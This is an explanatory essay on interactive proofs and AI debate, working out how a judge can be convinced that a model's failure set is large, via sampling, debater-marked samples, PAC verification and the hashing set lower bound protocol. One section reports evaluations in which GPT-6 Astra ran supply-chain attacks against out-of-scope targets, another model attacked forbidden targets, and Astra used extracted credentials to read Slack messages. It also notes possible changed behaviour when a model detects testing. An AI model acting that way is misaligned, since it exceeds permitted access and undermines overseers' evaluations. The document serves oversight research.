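# Interactive proofs that a model's failure set is large, as evidence in AI debate

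## What it takes to prove that a model fails often

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. Two groups of computer scientists independently developed the idea in 1985 to study computation. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have used it as a model of supervision, in which the prover represents an AI system and the verifier represents a person with little time to decide whether to believe it. When two AI systems argue against each other in front of that person, the setup is called debate.

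Much of this work concerns a single answer, such as whether a contract that an AI system drafted contains a mistake. The claim that a model often fails is about the whole model. Critics usually support it by producing an input on which the model fails, which shows that the model can fail but not how often. Safety arguments tend to depend on how often. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One of the four claims a developer must defend in it is that, once training has settled, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. To refute that claim, a critic has to show that mistakes are more common than the stated fraction, so one mistake isn't enough.

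### The parties and what each can do

A model's *failure set* is the set of all inputs on which it fails, by a standard that all sides accept beforehand. For a medical chatbot, failure might mean recommending a dangerous dose. Many models generate their answers partly at random, so the same input can lead to a failure once and a correct answer the next time. In that case, one can count *seeds* instead of inputs, where a seed is the random bits that determine both the input and the model's answer.

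The judge, who plays the verifier, can look at what the model did with one input and decide whether that input belongs to the failure set. This *membership check* is all the judge can do unaided, apart from simple arithmetic and bookkeeping. A *witness* is a single failing input that a debater gives the judge to check.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each commit to an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can object that the passport won't arrive in time, Bob can reply that an expedited one takes two weeks, and the judge need only assess the point where one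 side runs out of replies. The method rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as an empirical question. They also analysed a version in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, roughly a feasible amount of time. With one agent supplying a proof, such a judge can settle the questions in NP, which are those whose yes-answers have short checkable proofs. With two agents arguing over many rounds, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes counting exponentially large collections whose members can each be checked quickly, and a failure set can be such a collection. They offered these results only as analogies. In their one experiment with trained systems, which was small, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier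 that saw just six of them. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

With a single prover, no opponent can object to a false claim, so the rules have to protect the verifier. *Completeness* means the verifier accepts a true statement with high probability when the prover follows the rules. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects a false statement with high probability whatever the prover does. Wu's Penn State lecture notes, *Interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur games*, set the probability of acceptance at 2/3 or more for true statements and 1/3 or less for false ones. The exact numbers hardly matter, because repeating the protocol makes errors less likely.

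In Wu's first example, a prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ in more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, renames its points at random, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and would get twenty right answers in a row less than once in a million attempts. The verifier is convinced without receiving a certificate of the difference. The verifier's random choices are essential, because interaction with a verifier that makes none can prove nothing beyond NP.

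That trick works because the verifier knows exactly what a network is and can scramble one, but human judgment has no such exact definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore models human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that the parties can query but not inspect. When a debater queries the oracle, it is predicting what a person would say. When the judge queries it, a person has to answer, so the number of the judge's queries measures how much human work is needed. For a failure set, each membership check is one such query.

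A result *relativizes* if it remains valid when all parties have access to the same oracle. Some of the most famous theorems about interactive proofs do not relativize, including the theorem that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) obtain single-prover proofs with an oracle, but under extra assumptions, for instance that a small fraction of wrong oracle answers never changes the result. According to Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the black-box setting has always been standard in debate theory.

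A judge who can check only one case at a time can still settle many questions. In one protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is supposedly wrong, and the judge inspects only that step. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size. This works because a wrong computation contains at least one wrong step for the opponent to point to. But when a debater exaggerates how often a model fails, there is no obvious single error to point to.

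### Three claims that sound alike

In a small invented example, the inputs are strings of three bits, x1, x2 and x3, and the model fails when x1 and x2 are both 1, or when x3 is 1. The model fails on five of the eight possible inputs (001, 011, 101, 110 and 111) and handles 000, 010 and 100 correctly. The failure set F therefore has size |F| = 5.

A critic of this model could make any of these claims:

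- Some input fails: |F| ≥ 1.
- At least K inputs fail: |F| ≥ K, for some stated number K.
- The failure rate is at least p: an input drawn from a stated source D lands in F with probability at least p.

Suppose the critic shows the witness 110. The judge checks it, finds that x1 and x2 are both 1, and now knows that some input fails. The judge has learned almost nothing about the size of F, because a model that failed only on 110 would have produced the same evidence. The witness guarantees that the failure rate is at least the probability of that one input under D, which is 1/8 if all eight inputs are equally likely. That bound is high only because the example has so few inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are about 10^470 different prompts of a hundred tokens. If they were all equally likely, one witness would guarantee a failure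 rate of only 10^-470. Real users don't type random tokens, but almost any particular long prompt is still extremely rare.

The size of F also doesn't determine the failure rate, which depends on how often the source sends each input. When every input is equally likely, the rate is |F| divided by the number of inputs, here 5/8. If the source instead sends 000 nine times out of ten and splits the remaining tenth equally among the other seven inputs, F stays the same but the rate falls to 5/70, about 7%. If the source sends only 110, the rate is 1, and a single witness is enough to prove it, given knowledge of the source. The critic therefore has to specify where the inputs come from before a claim about the failure rate has a definite meaning.

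The simplest way to prove that at least K inputs fail is to list K of them. For example, five distinct witnesses and five membership checks prove that |F| ≥ 5. But the judge's work grows in proportion to K. Checking a million failures at a minute each would take about eight years of forty-hour weeks, and a million is a negligible share of 10^470.

A proof that needs less checking has to give something up, usually exactness. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about scientific literature. Alice wants to show that a majority of papers support some conclusion, and she lists 2/3 of them as supporting it. If there is no majority, she has falsely listed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her list, so Bob catches her with probability at least 1/4 each time he checks a random paper from it. But if she lists 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn the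 majority, and Bob has to check all 50. The two cases differ in their *gap*, the factor between the claimed size and the smaller size that the protocol must still reject. The gap is at least 4/3 in the first case and can be as small as 50/49 in the second. Random spot checks need a gap of this kind, and they can't tell a million failures from 999,999 without a very large number of checks. If both debaters can count the set, they don't need a gap. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states exactly how many primes lie below some limit and how many fall in each half of the range. Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they keep halving until the judge has a single number to check.

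### When a witness is missing or unwelcome

Often a witness is available and harmless but doesn't settle the dispute, which is about the size of the failure set. The developer agrees that the model failed on that prompt, but says that every model fails on something and that such cases are too rare to matter. More witnesses of the same sort won't help much, since a critic with a lot of computing power can find a hundred failures whether the set is huge or tiny.

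There may also be reason to think that failures exist when nobody has found a failing input. For example, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a given fraction of questions from a stated distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Debate theory has a related difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one step of an argument is false but, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it, neither debater can feasibly work out which.

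Some witnesses should not be seen by anyone. If a model fails by writing out a workable recipe for a nerve agent, a judge who checks the failure has to read the recipe, and anyone who has the input can get the recipe from the model again. Irving and colleagues hoped that an honest debater could warn of a harmful answer while most of it stayed hidden. That is plausible for one bad answer with a telltale part, but it is less reassuring when the claim is about how often the model fails, because the judge may then have to look at many such parts.

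The hardest situation for this approach is a fault that appears only in aggregate. Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects one group somewhat more often than another equally qualified group, but each rejection is defensible on its own. A judge who reviews one application at a time finds no failures, and the failure set as defined above is empty, though something is clearly wrong with the model. Sometimes it helps to redefine a case as a pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's group. The model fails on a pair if it accepts one application and rejects the other, which a judge can check.

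When a claim cannot be recast this way, it is about a probability, and there is no set of failures to measure. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras discuss a debater that claims there is a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in a certain study. One person's verdict cannot confirm or refute this, so their protocol polls many raters and compares the proportion who find a flaw with 3/4. Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence raise a similar problem. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They wanted experiments before anyone relied on this.

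This leaves two questions. Can a debater convince a judge who checks one case at a time that a failure set is large, without going through the whole set? And can the debater do so without showing any failing input?

Since 1986, complexity theory has had a way to prove that a set is large without listing its members. In Goldwasser and Sipser's set lower bound protocol, the judge uses a random hash function to set a condition, and the prover must reply with a member of the set that meets it, which is much easier when the set is large. No published debate protocol appears to use this to show that a model fails often. In the recent debate protocol from Li and colleagues, one debater samples the other's sub-claims. The single-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues, which aren't debates, also use spot checks when the computation can tolerate a few wrong oracle answers. The set lower bound protocol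 would suit a critic who has a failing input but needs to show that there are many. As Wu describes it, though, the prover still replies with an element of the set, so the critic would have to give the judge a failing input to check. A critic who has none, or is afraid to show one, needs another method.

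## Random sampling by the judge, and where it stops working

A judge can estimate a failure rate without a debater by drawing inputs at random from the agreed source, checking each one and counting the failures. This takes an afternoon when failures are common, but it can take longer than a lifetime when they are rare, and a debater can take over only part of the work.

### How many checks the judge needs

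Suppose the model fails at rate p and the judge checks n independently drawn inputs. Each draw misses the failure set with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). To keep the chance of seeing no failure below δ, the judge needs about ln(1/δ)/p checks. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. If the model fails on 10% of inputs, the judge needs about 30 checks. If it fails on one input in a million, the judge needs about three million. At one minute per check, that would take about 24 years of forty-hour weeks.

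The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when the judge finds no failures. After n checks without a failure, the judge can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean checks rule out a rate above 1% at that confidence, but they provide almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million.

A failure that the judge finds by random sampling is much stronger evidence of a large failure set than one that a critic searched for. Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of at most one in a million, and the judge finds a failure among 1,000 random inputs. If the claim were true, the chance of this would be at most one in a thousand. This calculation is valid only if the judge draws the inputs.

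One failure still doesn't show what the rate is. If the judge draws 30 inputs and one of them fails, the 95% lower bound on the rate is only about 0.17%. To confirm a claimed rate, the judge needs to see enough failures to count, and needs a gap between the claimed rate and the rates to be rejected. Suppose a critic claims that the rate is at least p, and the judge wants to reject the claim whenever the true rate is p/2 or less. The judge can draw 40/p inputs and accept if at least 30 of them fail. If the true rate is p, the sample contains 40 failures on average, and at least 30 about 95% of the time. If the true rate is p/2, it contains 20 on average, and at least 30 only about 2% of the time. For p = 10% this means 400 checks, or just under seven hours. For p = one in a million it means 40 million checks, or about 320 years of full-time work. A narrower gap requires more checks, roughly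 1,000/p to tell p from 0.9p.

### A published rate that sampling can settle

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it had tested before release. The failure was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. AISI ran the model in a simulation, with the filters meant to block such activity switched off, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) that Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of its runs. Of two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did.

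Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs, so estimating the error bars requires an assumption. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that produces both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Astra's 95% interval would then be about 18% to 43%, and Sol's about 2% to 17%. With 500 runs each, Astra's interval would shrink to about 25% to 33%.

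Even 48 runs would be enough to show that Astra fails in this simulation more than one time in ten. They would not show that GPT-5.5 is safer than Sol, because a model with no attacks in 48 runs could still attack up to 6% of the time. Samples this small are realistic for long autonomous tasks. In another cyber exercise, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, an average of about 17 per model. A model with no failures in 17 runs could still fail 16% of the time. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which it says keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough. This avoids wasting runs on failures already known to be common, but it can't make a rare failure appear sooner.

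These intervals apply only to the source the runs came from. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation, and more runs of the same simulation wouldn't resolve that.

A test by the developer, OpenAI, shows how much the source matters. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving models extremely hard hacking problems with an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. So Sol did worse than Astra in OpenAI's test and better in AISI's. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the tests used different tasks and counted different things as failures. But neither percentage can be read as a model's general rate of misbehavior. OpenAI says the same of its own result, and warns that a zero rate in this test doesn't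 establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

### Rarer failures

To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. It then looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning. Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at the higher levels of severity and Sol received 73. One of Astra's flags was for extracting a service's login credentials and using them to read Slack messages.

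That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra. If the flags are correct and independent, the 95% interval runs from about one in 2,300 to one in 1,100, which is precise enough to separate Astra from Sol. But that precision depends on checking 54,218 tasks. A person spending one minute on each would need more than five months of full-time work per model, and a long coding session takes more than a minute to assess. Even if none of the tasks had been flagged, the rate could still have been as high as one in 18,000.

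In this arrangement, something other than a person reads every case and picks out a few dozen, and a person would only have to look at those. A debater could do this reading and selecting in a dispute about a failure rate.

### Letting the debater do the reading

Suppose a critic claims that a chatbot fails in at least one conversation in a million, and a judge wants to reject the claim if the true rate is half that or less. The scheme below is a worked example, not a published protocol.

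1. The judge draws 40 million conversations at random from real traffic and sends them to the debater.
2. The debater has to mark 30 of them as failures.
3. The judge checks the 30 marked conversations and accepts the claim only if all of them are failures.

The probabilities are the same as when the judge worked alone, as long as an honest debater can recognise the failures. If the sample contains too few failures, a dishonest debater can't make up the shortfall with false marks, because the judge checks every mark. The judge now makes 30 checks instead of 40 million.

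With a larger sample, the judge can check even fewer conversations. Suppose the judge draws 400 million conversations and asks the critic to mark 365 failures among them. If the true failure rate is at most half of what the critic claims, the sample will almost certainly contain no more than 235 failures, so over a third of the marks must be false. If the judge checks eight marks at random, it will accept such a claim less than 4% of the time.

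The judge still has to draw and send the whole sample, and the debater has to read it. For a popular chatbot with stored conversations, a sample of 40 million may be manageable. For an agent whose tasks take an hour each, 40 million runs would take over 4,500 years of running time, though many computers could share the work. Before release, there is no real traffic to sample. Sending users' conversations to an untrusted system also raises a privacy problem. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) studies how a verifier can learn from an untrusted prover without exposing its own sample, and notes that information can leak through the verifier's messages and its decision to accept or reject. The judge also still looks at failing inputs, between eight and 30 of them here, so the scheme doesn't help when even one is too dangerous to show.

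The scheme also supports only a lower bound on the failure rate. A critic who wants the rate to look high gains nothing by leaving failures unmarked, so the judge can ignore the unmarked cases. If a developer is instead arguing that the rate is low, the judge has to check those cases, because the developer has a reason to leave failures out. In OpenAI's simulation, 34 flags that hold up would support a lower bound on how often Astra misbehaves, but an upper bound depends on what the flagging missed. If a person checked 1,000 unflagged tasks and found nothing wrong, up to 0.3% of all unflagged tasks could still be failures. That would be about 160 tasks, nearly five times the number flagged.

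Computer scientists have studied this more general problem, in which the prover may want the error rate to look high or low, under the name *PAC verification*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard definition of successful learning from random examples. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff started this line of work so that a verifier could check the results of an untrusted learner. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) summarises the prover's task as showing that a trained model is probably approximately correct for a given source of examples and a given class of possible models. Mutreja and Shafer later extended the idea to other statistical algorithms.

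The full guarantee doesn't translate directly into a failure rate. Goldwasser and colleagues concentrate on agnostic learning, which compares a model with the best one in its class, and the best model in a poor class can still fail often. Their way of dividing the labelling between verifier and prover is more relevant. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives how many examples this takes to estimate a model's error to within η. The verifier sends the prover about 1/η² unlabelled examples and gets back the correct answers. It also needs about 1/η examples whose correct answers it already knows, which it hides from the prover to catch false labels. Leaving out constant factors, an estimate to within 1% takes 10,000 examples sent and 100 hidden ones, and an estimate to within one in a million takes a trillion sent and a million hidden ones. The critic's one-sided claim takes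 much less checking because the judge doesn't have to look for omissions.

Adding a second debater removes most of the remaining checks. In a protocol from Canetti and colleagues, the learner, who has the judge's role, sends the same random examples to two provers, at least one of whom is honest. If their answers differ on any examples, the learner picks one of those examples, checks its true answer, and then relies on the prover who was right. This takes only one check however large the sample is, although someone still has to draw the examples.

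### Why the judge can't avoid the draws

Canetti and colleagues prove that if the judge knows the source only through samples, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to 1/η. This holds even if there are two competing provers and the judge can look up the truth about any example.

The same reasoning applies to failure rates. Two sources of user prompts could be identical except that one produces a certain failing prompt with probability p and the other never produces it. Both debaters agree that the model fails on this prompt, and the judge can confirm it. They disagree only about whether users ever type it. Until the prompt appears in the judge's sample, everything the judge has seen is consistent with both sources, and a dishonest debater can argue exactly as an honest one would if the other source were the real one. The prompt is unlikely to appear in a sample much smaller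 than 1/p. If the rate is one in a million, the judge needs on the order of a million inputs, however good the debaters are.

For some problems, a prover can reduce the number of samples a verifier needs. Chiesa and Gur introduced the study of proofs about unknown distributions in 2018. The verifier draws samples from a distribution over k possible items, and a prover who knows the distribution tries to convince the verifier that it has some property. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* recounts a result by Herman and Rothblum on three quantities: the number of items that can occur, the entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) and the distance from uniform. Ignoring logarithmic factors, estimating any of them takes about k samples without help, but only about √k with a prover and two messages.

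The number of samples needed to estimate a failure rate p depends on p and not on the number of possible inputs, k, because a failure is a single event that the judge can recognise. A protocol that needs about √k samples is therefore no improvement for this purpose. If there are 10^470 possible prompts, √k is 10^235, while plain sampling needs 40 million draws for a rate of one in a million. Herman and Rothblum's result on how many items can occur is more useful for claims about how many different failures users can run into, which is what it measures if the judge keeps only the failures from the sample. A proof about that number could be practical for something like an online form with a million possible entries, where √k is a thousand.

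The dependence on √k is also hard to remove for some properties. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) explains Chiesa and Gur's argument for the case where the prover claims that a distribution is uniform. An honest prover's answers would depend only on the uniform distribution, which the verifier already knows, so the verifier could work out those answers alone. A proof that needed fewer than about √k samples would therefore give a test that needs equally few samples and no prover, which is known to be impossible.

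Canonne and colleagues found that the opposite claim, that a distribution is far from uniform, is far easier to prove. With a prover, the verifier needs only a constant number of samples, while without one it needs about k/log k. An adapted version of the two-network test in Wu's notes shows why. The prover is given an item and has to say whether it came from the unknown distribution or the uniform one. If the two are far apart, a prover who knows the unknown distribution will guess right noticeably more than half the time.

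The guessing game, in which the prover just says which source an input came from, needs a constant number of samples only when the two distributions differ by a fixed amount. If one conversation in a million is a failure, the traffic differs by one part in a million from the same traffic with its failures removed. The prover would then beat chance by one in two million, and the judge would again need millions of draws.

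Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum drop the assumption that the prover knows the distribution, in recent work that Canonne and colleagues describe as independent of their own. The verifier uses fewer than about √k samples, too few to test the distribution without help, and the prover uses fewer than k, too few to learn it. This is closer to a real debater's position, since nobody knows the exact distribution of user traffic. The three researchers again study whether distributions are far apart, so rare failures still take many samples to detect.

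The lower bound from Canetti and colleagues does not cover a judge who knows exactly how the source produces its inputs. Suppose a program turns a random 100-bit seed into a prompt, and the model fails on 2^50 of the 2^100 possible seeds. That is about 10^15 failures, but the judge would have to draw about 10^15 seeds, on average, to find one, so sampling is hopeless even if a debater does the reading. In lecture notes on randomness and computation, Rubinfeld and Lin (2026) first consider random sampling as a way to prove that a set is large, but drop it because the number of trials grows with the total number of possibilities divided by the number in the set. They then turn to hashing, which leaves the search for members of the set to the prover.

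## The hashing protocol for proving that a set is large

When a model fails on 2^50 of 2^100 possible seeds, random draws almost never hit a failure. A hash function lets the judge draw from a much smaller space by giving each seed one of 2^51 labels, so many seeds share each label. The judge draws a label at random, and the debater has to find a failing seed with that label. If the 2^50 failures mostly get different labels, such a seed exists more than a third of the time. If the model fails on only half as many seeds, one exists at most a quarter of the time.

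The MIT lecture notes *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory* (Sudan and Glasser, 2007) begin with two kinds of claims about size that don't need hashing. If the claimed size is small, the prover can list that many members. If the prover claims that every possible string is in the set, the verifier can pick one at random and ask for a proof that it belongs. Hashing is for sets that are too large to list but make up too small a share of all strings for random draws to hit.

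### One round of the protocol

Before the exchange, both sides agree on the model, the standard for failure and the claimed size K. The judge chooses a whole number k that puts K/2^k between 1/4 and 1/2. If the inputs are strings of n bits, a round has three steps:

1. The judge draws a random hash function h, which turns n-bit strings into k-bit labels, and a random k-bit target y. The judge sends both to the prover.
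2. The prover looks for a member x of the failure set with h(x) = y, and sends it to the judge.
3. The judge computes h(x), which is simple arithmetic, and runs one membership check on x. The prover wins the round if h(x) = y and the model fails on x.

KTH's *Homework IV, Theoreticians Toolkit 2009/2010* (2010) sets this form of the protocol as an exercise. In UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025), the prover may also send a certificate, extra information that makes membership easy to check. Sudan and Glasser go further and let the prover prove membership with another interactive proof. In a debate, the two sides could argue about whether the model failed on x before the judge decides, and the argument would concern only that input.

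Suppose a critic claims that the three-bit model from earlier fails on at least two inputs. Then K = 2 and k = 2, so there are four possible labels. Suppose the judge's coin tosses produce a hash whose first bit is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x3 is 1, and whose second bit is 1 when x2 and x3 are equal.

| Input | Does the model fail? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | 01 |
| 001 | yes | 10 |
| 010 | no | 00 |
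| 011 | yes | 11 |
| 100 | no | 11 |
| 101 | yes | 00 |
| 110 | yes | 10 |
| 111 | yes | 01 |

If the target is 11, only 011 and 100 have the right label. The model handles 100 correctly, so the critic has to send 011. The witness 110 was enough to show that the model can fail, but its label is 10, so the critic can't use it for this target. This critic can answer any of the four targets because the five failures cover all four labels. If the model failed only on 110, the critic could answer only the target 10, which comes up a quarter of the time.

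### How random the hash has to be

Ideally, the hash would give every input its own independent random label. But nobody could write such a function down, since for 100-bit seeds it would be a table with 2^100 entries. A *pairwise independent* hash is enough. Under such a hash, any two different inputs get independent, uniformly random labels. The lecture slides for the Indian Institute of Science's *Computational Complexity Theory* state the condition exactly. For any two distinct inputs x and x′, and any labels y and y′,

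Pr[h(x) = y and h(x′) = y′] = 1/2^(2k).

The judge can make a hash like this from random bits. The judge fills a table A, which has k rows and n columns, and a string b of k bits, then sets h(x) = Ax + b. All sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Each row of A selects some of the input bits, and their sum is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Adding the matching bit of b gives the label bit, so a 1 in b flips the result. The hash in the table above has this form.

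If x and x′ are different inputs, the prover learns nothing about the label of x′ from the label of x. Because b is uniformly random, h(x) is uniformly random for every A. The two labels differ by A(x + x′), because b cancels out. Since x and x′ differ somewhere, x + x′ contains at least one 1. In every row of A, the random bit at that position makes the result equally likely to be 0 or 1. The difference between the labels is therefore also uniformly random and independent of h(x).

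Choosing A and b takes 5,151 coin tosses for 100-bit seeds and 51-bit labels. The Indian Institute of Science slides give another version, h(x) = ax + b, where a and b are random elements of a finite field with 2^n elements and the label is the first k bits of the result. This version takes only 200 tosses for the same seeds.

In both versions, the judge can use even less randomness, because b and y serve the same purpose. Rubinfeld and Lin always use an all-zero target and randomize only the hash. Babai and Moran (1988) use random tables without b, which works when the target is random.

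The independence doesn't extend to larger groups of inputs. Under h(x) = Ax + b, the labels of three different inputs x, x′ and x″ determine the label of a fourth, x + x′ + x″. This weakens the guarantees when the judge asks for many members in a single round, but it doesn't affect the proof, which involves at most two inputs at once.

### Why a large set wins more often

Let F be the failure set and q = K/2^k. The prover can win a round only if at least one member of F has the label y.

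Suppose the claim is badly exaggerated, and F has at most K/2 members. Each member has the label y with probability 1/2^k, so the probability that at least one of them does is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most (K/2)/2^k = q/2. The prover can't raise this probability, because the judge rejects any x that has the wrong label or isn't a failure.

Now suppose the claim is true. We can assume that F has exactly K members, since extra members can only help the prover. Adding up each member's probability of having the label y gives q, but this overcounts the cases where several members have that label. Subtracting, for each pair of members, the probability that both have the label y removes at least as much as the sum overcounted. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and by pairwise independence this probability is 1/2^(2k) for each pair, so the total subtracted is less than q²/2.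 An honest prover therefore wins with probability at least q − q²/2, or q(1 − q/2).

With q = 1/2, a true claim wins at least 0.375 of the time and a claim of twice the true size wins at most 0.25 of the time. With q = 1/4, the figures are about 0.219 and 0.125. The judge has to choose k carefully because even a small set covers most of the labels if there are too few, and even a large set almost never has a member at the target if there are too many. Rubinfeld and Lin get the same bounds of 0.375 and 0.25, but for a false claim of four times the true size instead of twice, because they choose k so that q is between 1/2 and 1.

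If the true size is between K/2 and K, the protocol doesn't guarantee whether the judge will accept or reject. Acceptance is therefore evidence that the size is more than K/2, but not that it is at least K.

The argument against exaggerated claims doesn't use pairwise independence. According to UIC's notes, no function can spread a set over more labels than the set has members, so a random target is enough to protect the judge. Only the honest prover needs a good hash, because a bad one could give every failure the same label. Babai and Moran use this in one version of their protocol, where the prover supplies the hash and the judge then draws targets. The hash must come first, because a prover that had already seen the target could choose a hash that sends its only failing input there.

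### From a slight advantage to a reliable verdict

One round is weak evidence, since an honest prover can lose more than half the time. The judge therefore repeats it with a fresh hash and target each time, and counts the wins. For q = 1/2, the natural threshold for the proportion of wins is 0.3125, halfway between 0.25 and 0.375. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance that the proportion in m independent rounds differs from its expected value by t or more in a given direction is at most e^(−2mt²). Here t is 0.0625, so reducing that chance to 1% takes ln(100)/(2 × 0.0625²), or about 590 rounds.

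The judge accepts if the prover wins at least 185 of the 590 rounds. An honest prover can expect to win at least 221, and one that claims twice the true number of failures can expect to win at most about 148. The judge needs to make at most 185 membership checks, because the prover sends nothing when it has no answer and the judge can stop after 185 wins. The judge can also reject the claim the first time the prover sends an input that isn't a failure, since an honest prover never does this. At a minute each, 185 checks take just over three hours. The maximum number of checks is the same whether there are a million failures or 10^400.

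A dishonest prover can't improve its chances by coordinating its answers across rounds. Whether a winning answer exists in a given round depends only on that round's hash and target, which the judge draws independently for each round.

Hoeffding's bound is also conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 290 rounds would be enough. But if K is just over a quarter of a power of two, so that q is close to 1/4, the two probabilities are closer together and Hoeffding's bound gives about 1,050 rounds.

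The judge can check much less when the two sides disagree by a wide margin. Suppose the critic says that the model fails on at least one seed in a billion, and the developer says at most one in ten trillion, which is 10,000 times lower. The judge can then use fewer labels, so that if the critic's claim is true, the expected number of failures with the target label, λ, is about 100.

By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity differs from its average by d or more with probability at most its variance divided by d². Pairwise independence keeps the variance of the number of solutions no larger than its average, λ, as full independence would. Taking d = λ shows that an honest prover finds no solution with probability at most λ/λ² = 1/λ, which is 1% here. If the developer is right, the expected number of solutions is at most 100/10,000, so the chance that a dishonest critic has one is also at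 most 1%. A single membership check settles the dispute, where plain sampling would take billions of checks. In practice the number of labels must be a power of two, so λ may be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the second error may be as high as 2%.

When the gap is only a factor of two, the judge can ask for many members at once. For example, the judge again sets λ = 100 but asks for 75 different failing inputs that all have the target label. On average, there are 100 such inputs if the claim is true, and at most 50 if the claim is twice the true size. By Chebyshev's inequality, an honest prover falls short with probability at most 15%, and a dishonest one reaches 75 with probability at most 8%. These guarantees are weaker than the 1% from 590 rounds, but the judge needs only one exchange and at most 75 checks.

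They would be much better with a fully random hash. The number of solutions would then approximately follow a Poisson distribution, so an honest prover would fall short about 0.4% of the time, and a dishonest one would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. A pairwise independent hash doesn't guarantee these rates.

To get both errors below 1% with the simple hash, the judge can ask for a much longer list and check only part of it. Suppose the judge sets λ = 10,000 and asks for 9,000 inputs. An honest prover falls short at most 1% of the time. If the claimed size is twice the true size, more than 6,000 genuine solutions exist at most 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least a third of the list is false. A computer checks that all 9,000 inputs are different and have the right label, and the judge runs membership checks on 14 of them, chosen at random. A list that is one third false passes all 14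 checks about 0.3% of the time. A person therefore makes 14 checks instead of 185, but the prover has to find far more inputs.

A judge who cares only about the number of checks could also turn a narrow gap into a wide one by hashing lists of failures instead of single failures. If F has K members, there are K^14 lists of 14 failures, with repeats allowed. Halving F divides the number of lists by 2^14, or 16,384. The judge sets up the hash so that there are 128 solutions on average if the claim is true, and asks for one. Both errors are then at most 1/128, and the judge checks 14 inputs. In complexity theory the prover has unlimited power, so the size of the search doesn't matter. But a model with 2^50 failing seeds has 2^700 such lists, and no real debater could search them for a solution.

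Babai and Moran show that the protocol can separate any two set sizes that differ by a constant factor, however close to one. Factors below two take more work, though. When the judge asks for many members at once, distinguishing K from 0.9K instead of K/2 makes the permitted deviation five times smaller, so λ has to be about 25 times larger for the same guarantee.

### Why this failing input proves more than a witness

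The prover's last message is a member of the failure set, so the protocol doesn't help when failing inputs are too dangerous to show. This input also looks no different from a witness. Someone who saw it without the hash and the target would learn no more about the size of the set.

A failing input is evidence of size because the judge's random choice determined which inputs would count. Imagine someone who claims to have about 180 cousins. Introducing one of them proves very little, since a person with a single cousin could do the same. But suppose a sceptic names a random date and asks for a cousin with that birthday. A person with 180 cousins can produce one about 39% of the time, a person with 90 about 22% of the time, and a person with one cousin almost never. After a few hundred dates, the sceptic could tell whether the person has anything like 180 cousins.

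The same holds for a critic with one failing input, because that input works against a random target only once in 2^k attempts on average. When q = 1/2, each win multiplies the odds of the claimed size against half that size by at least 1.5. In the version with a gap of 10,000, the factor is at least 99.

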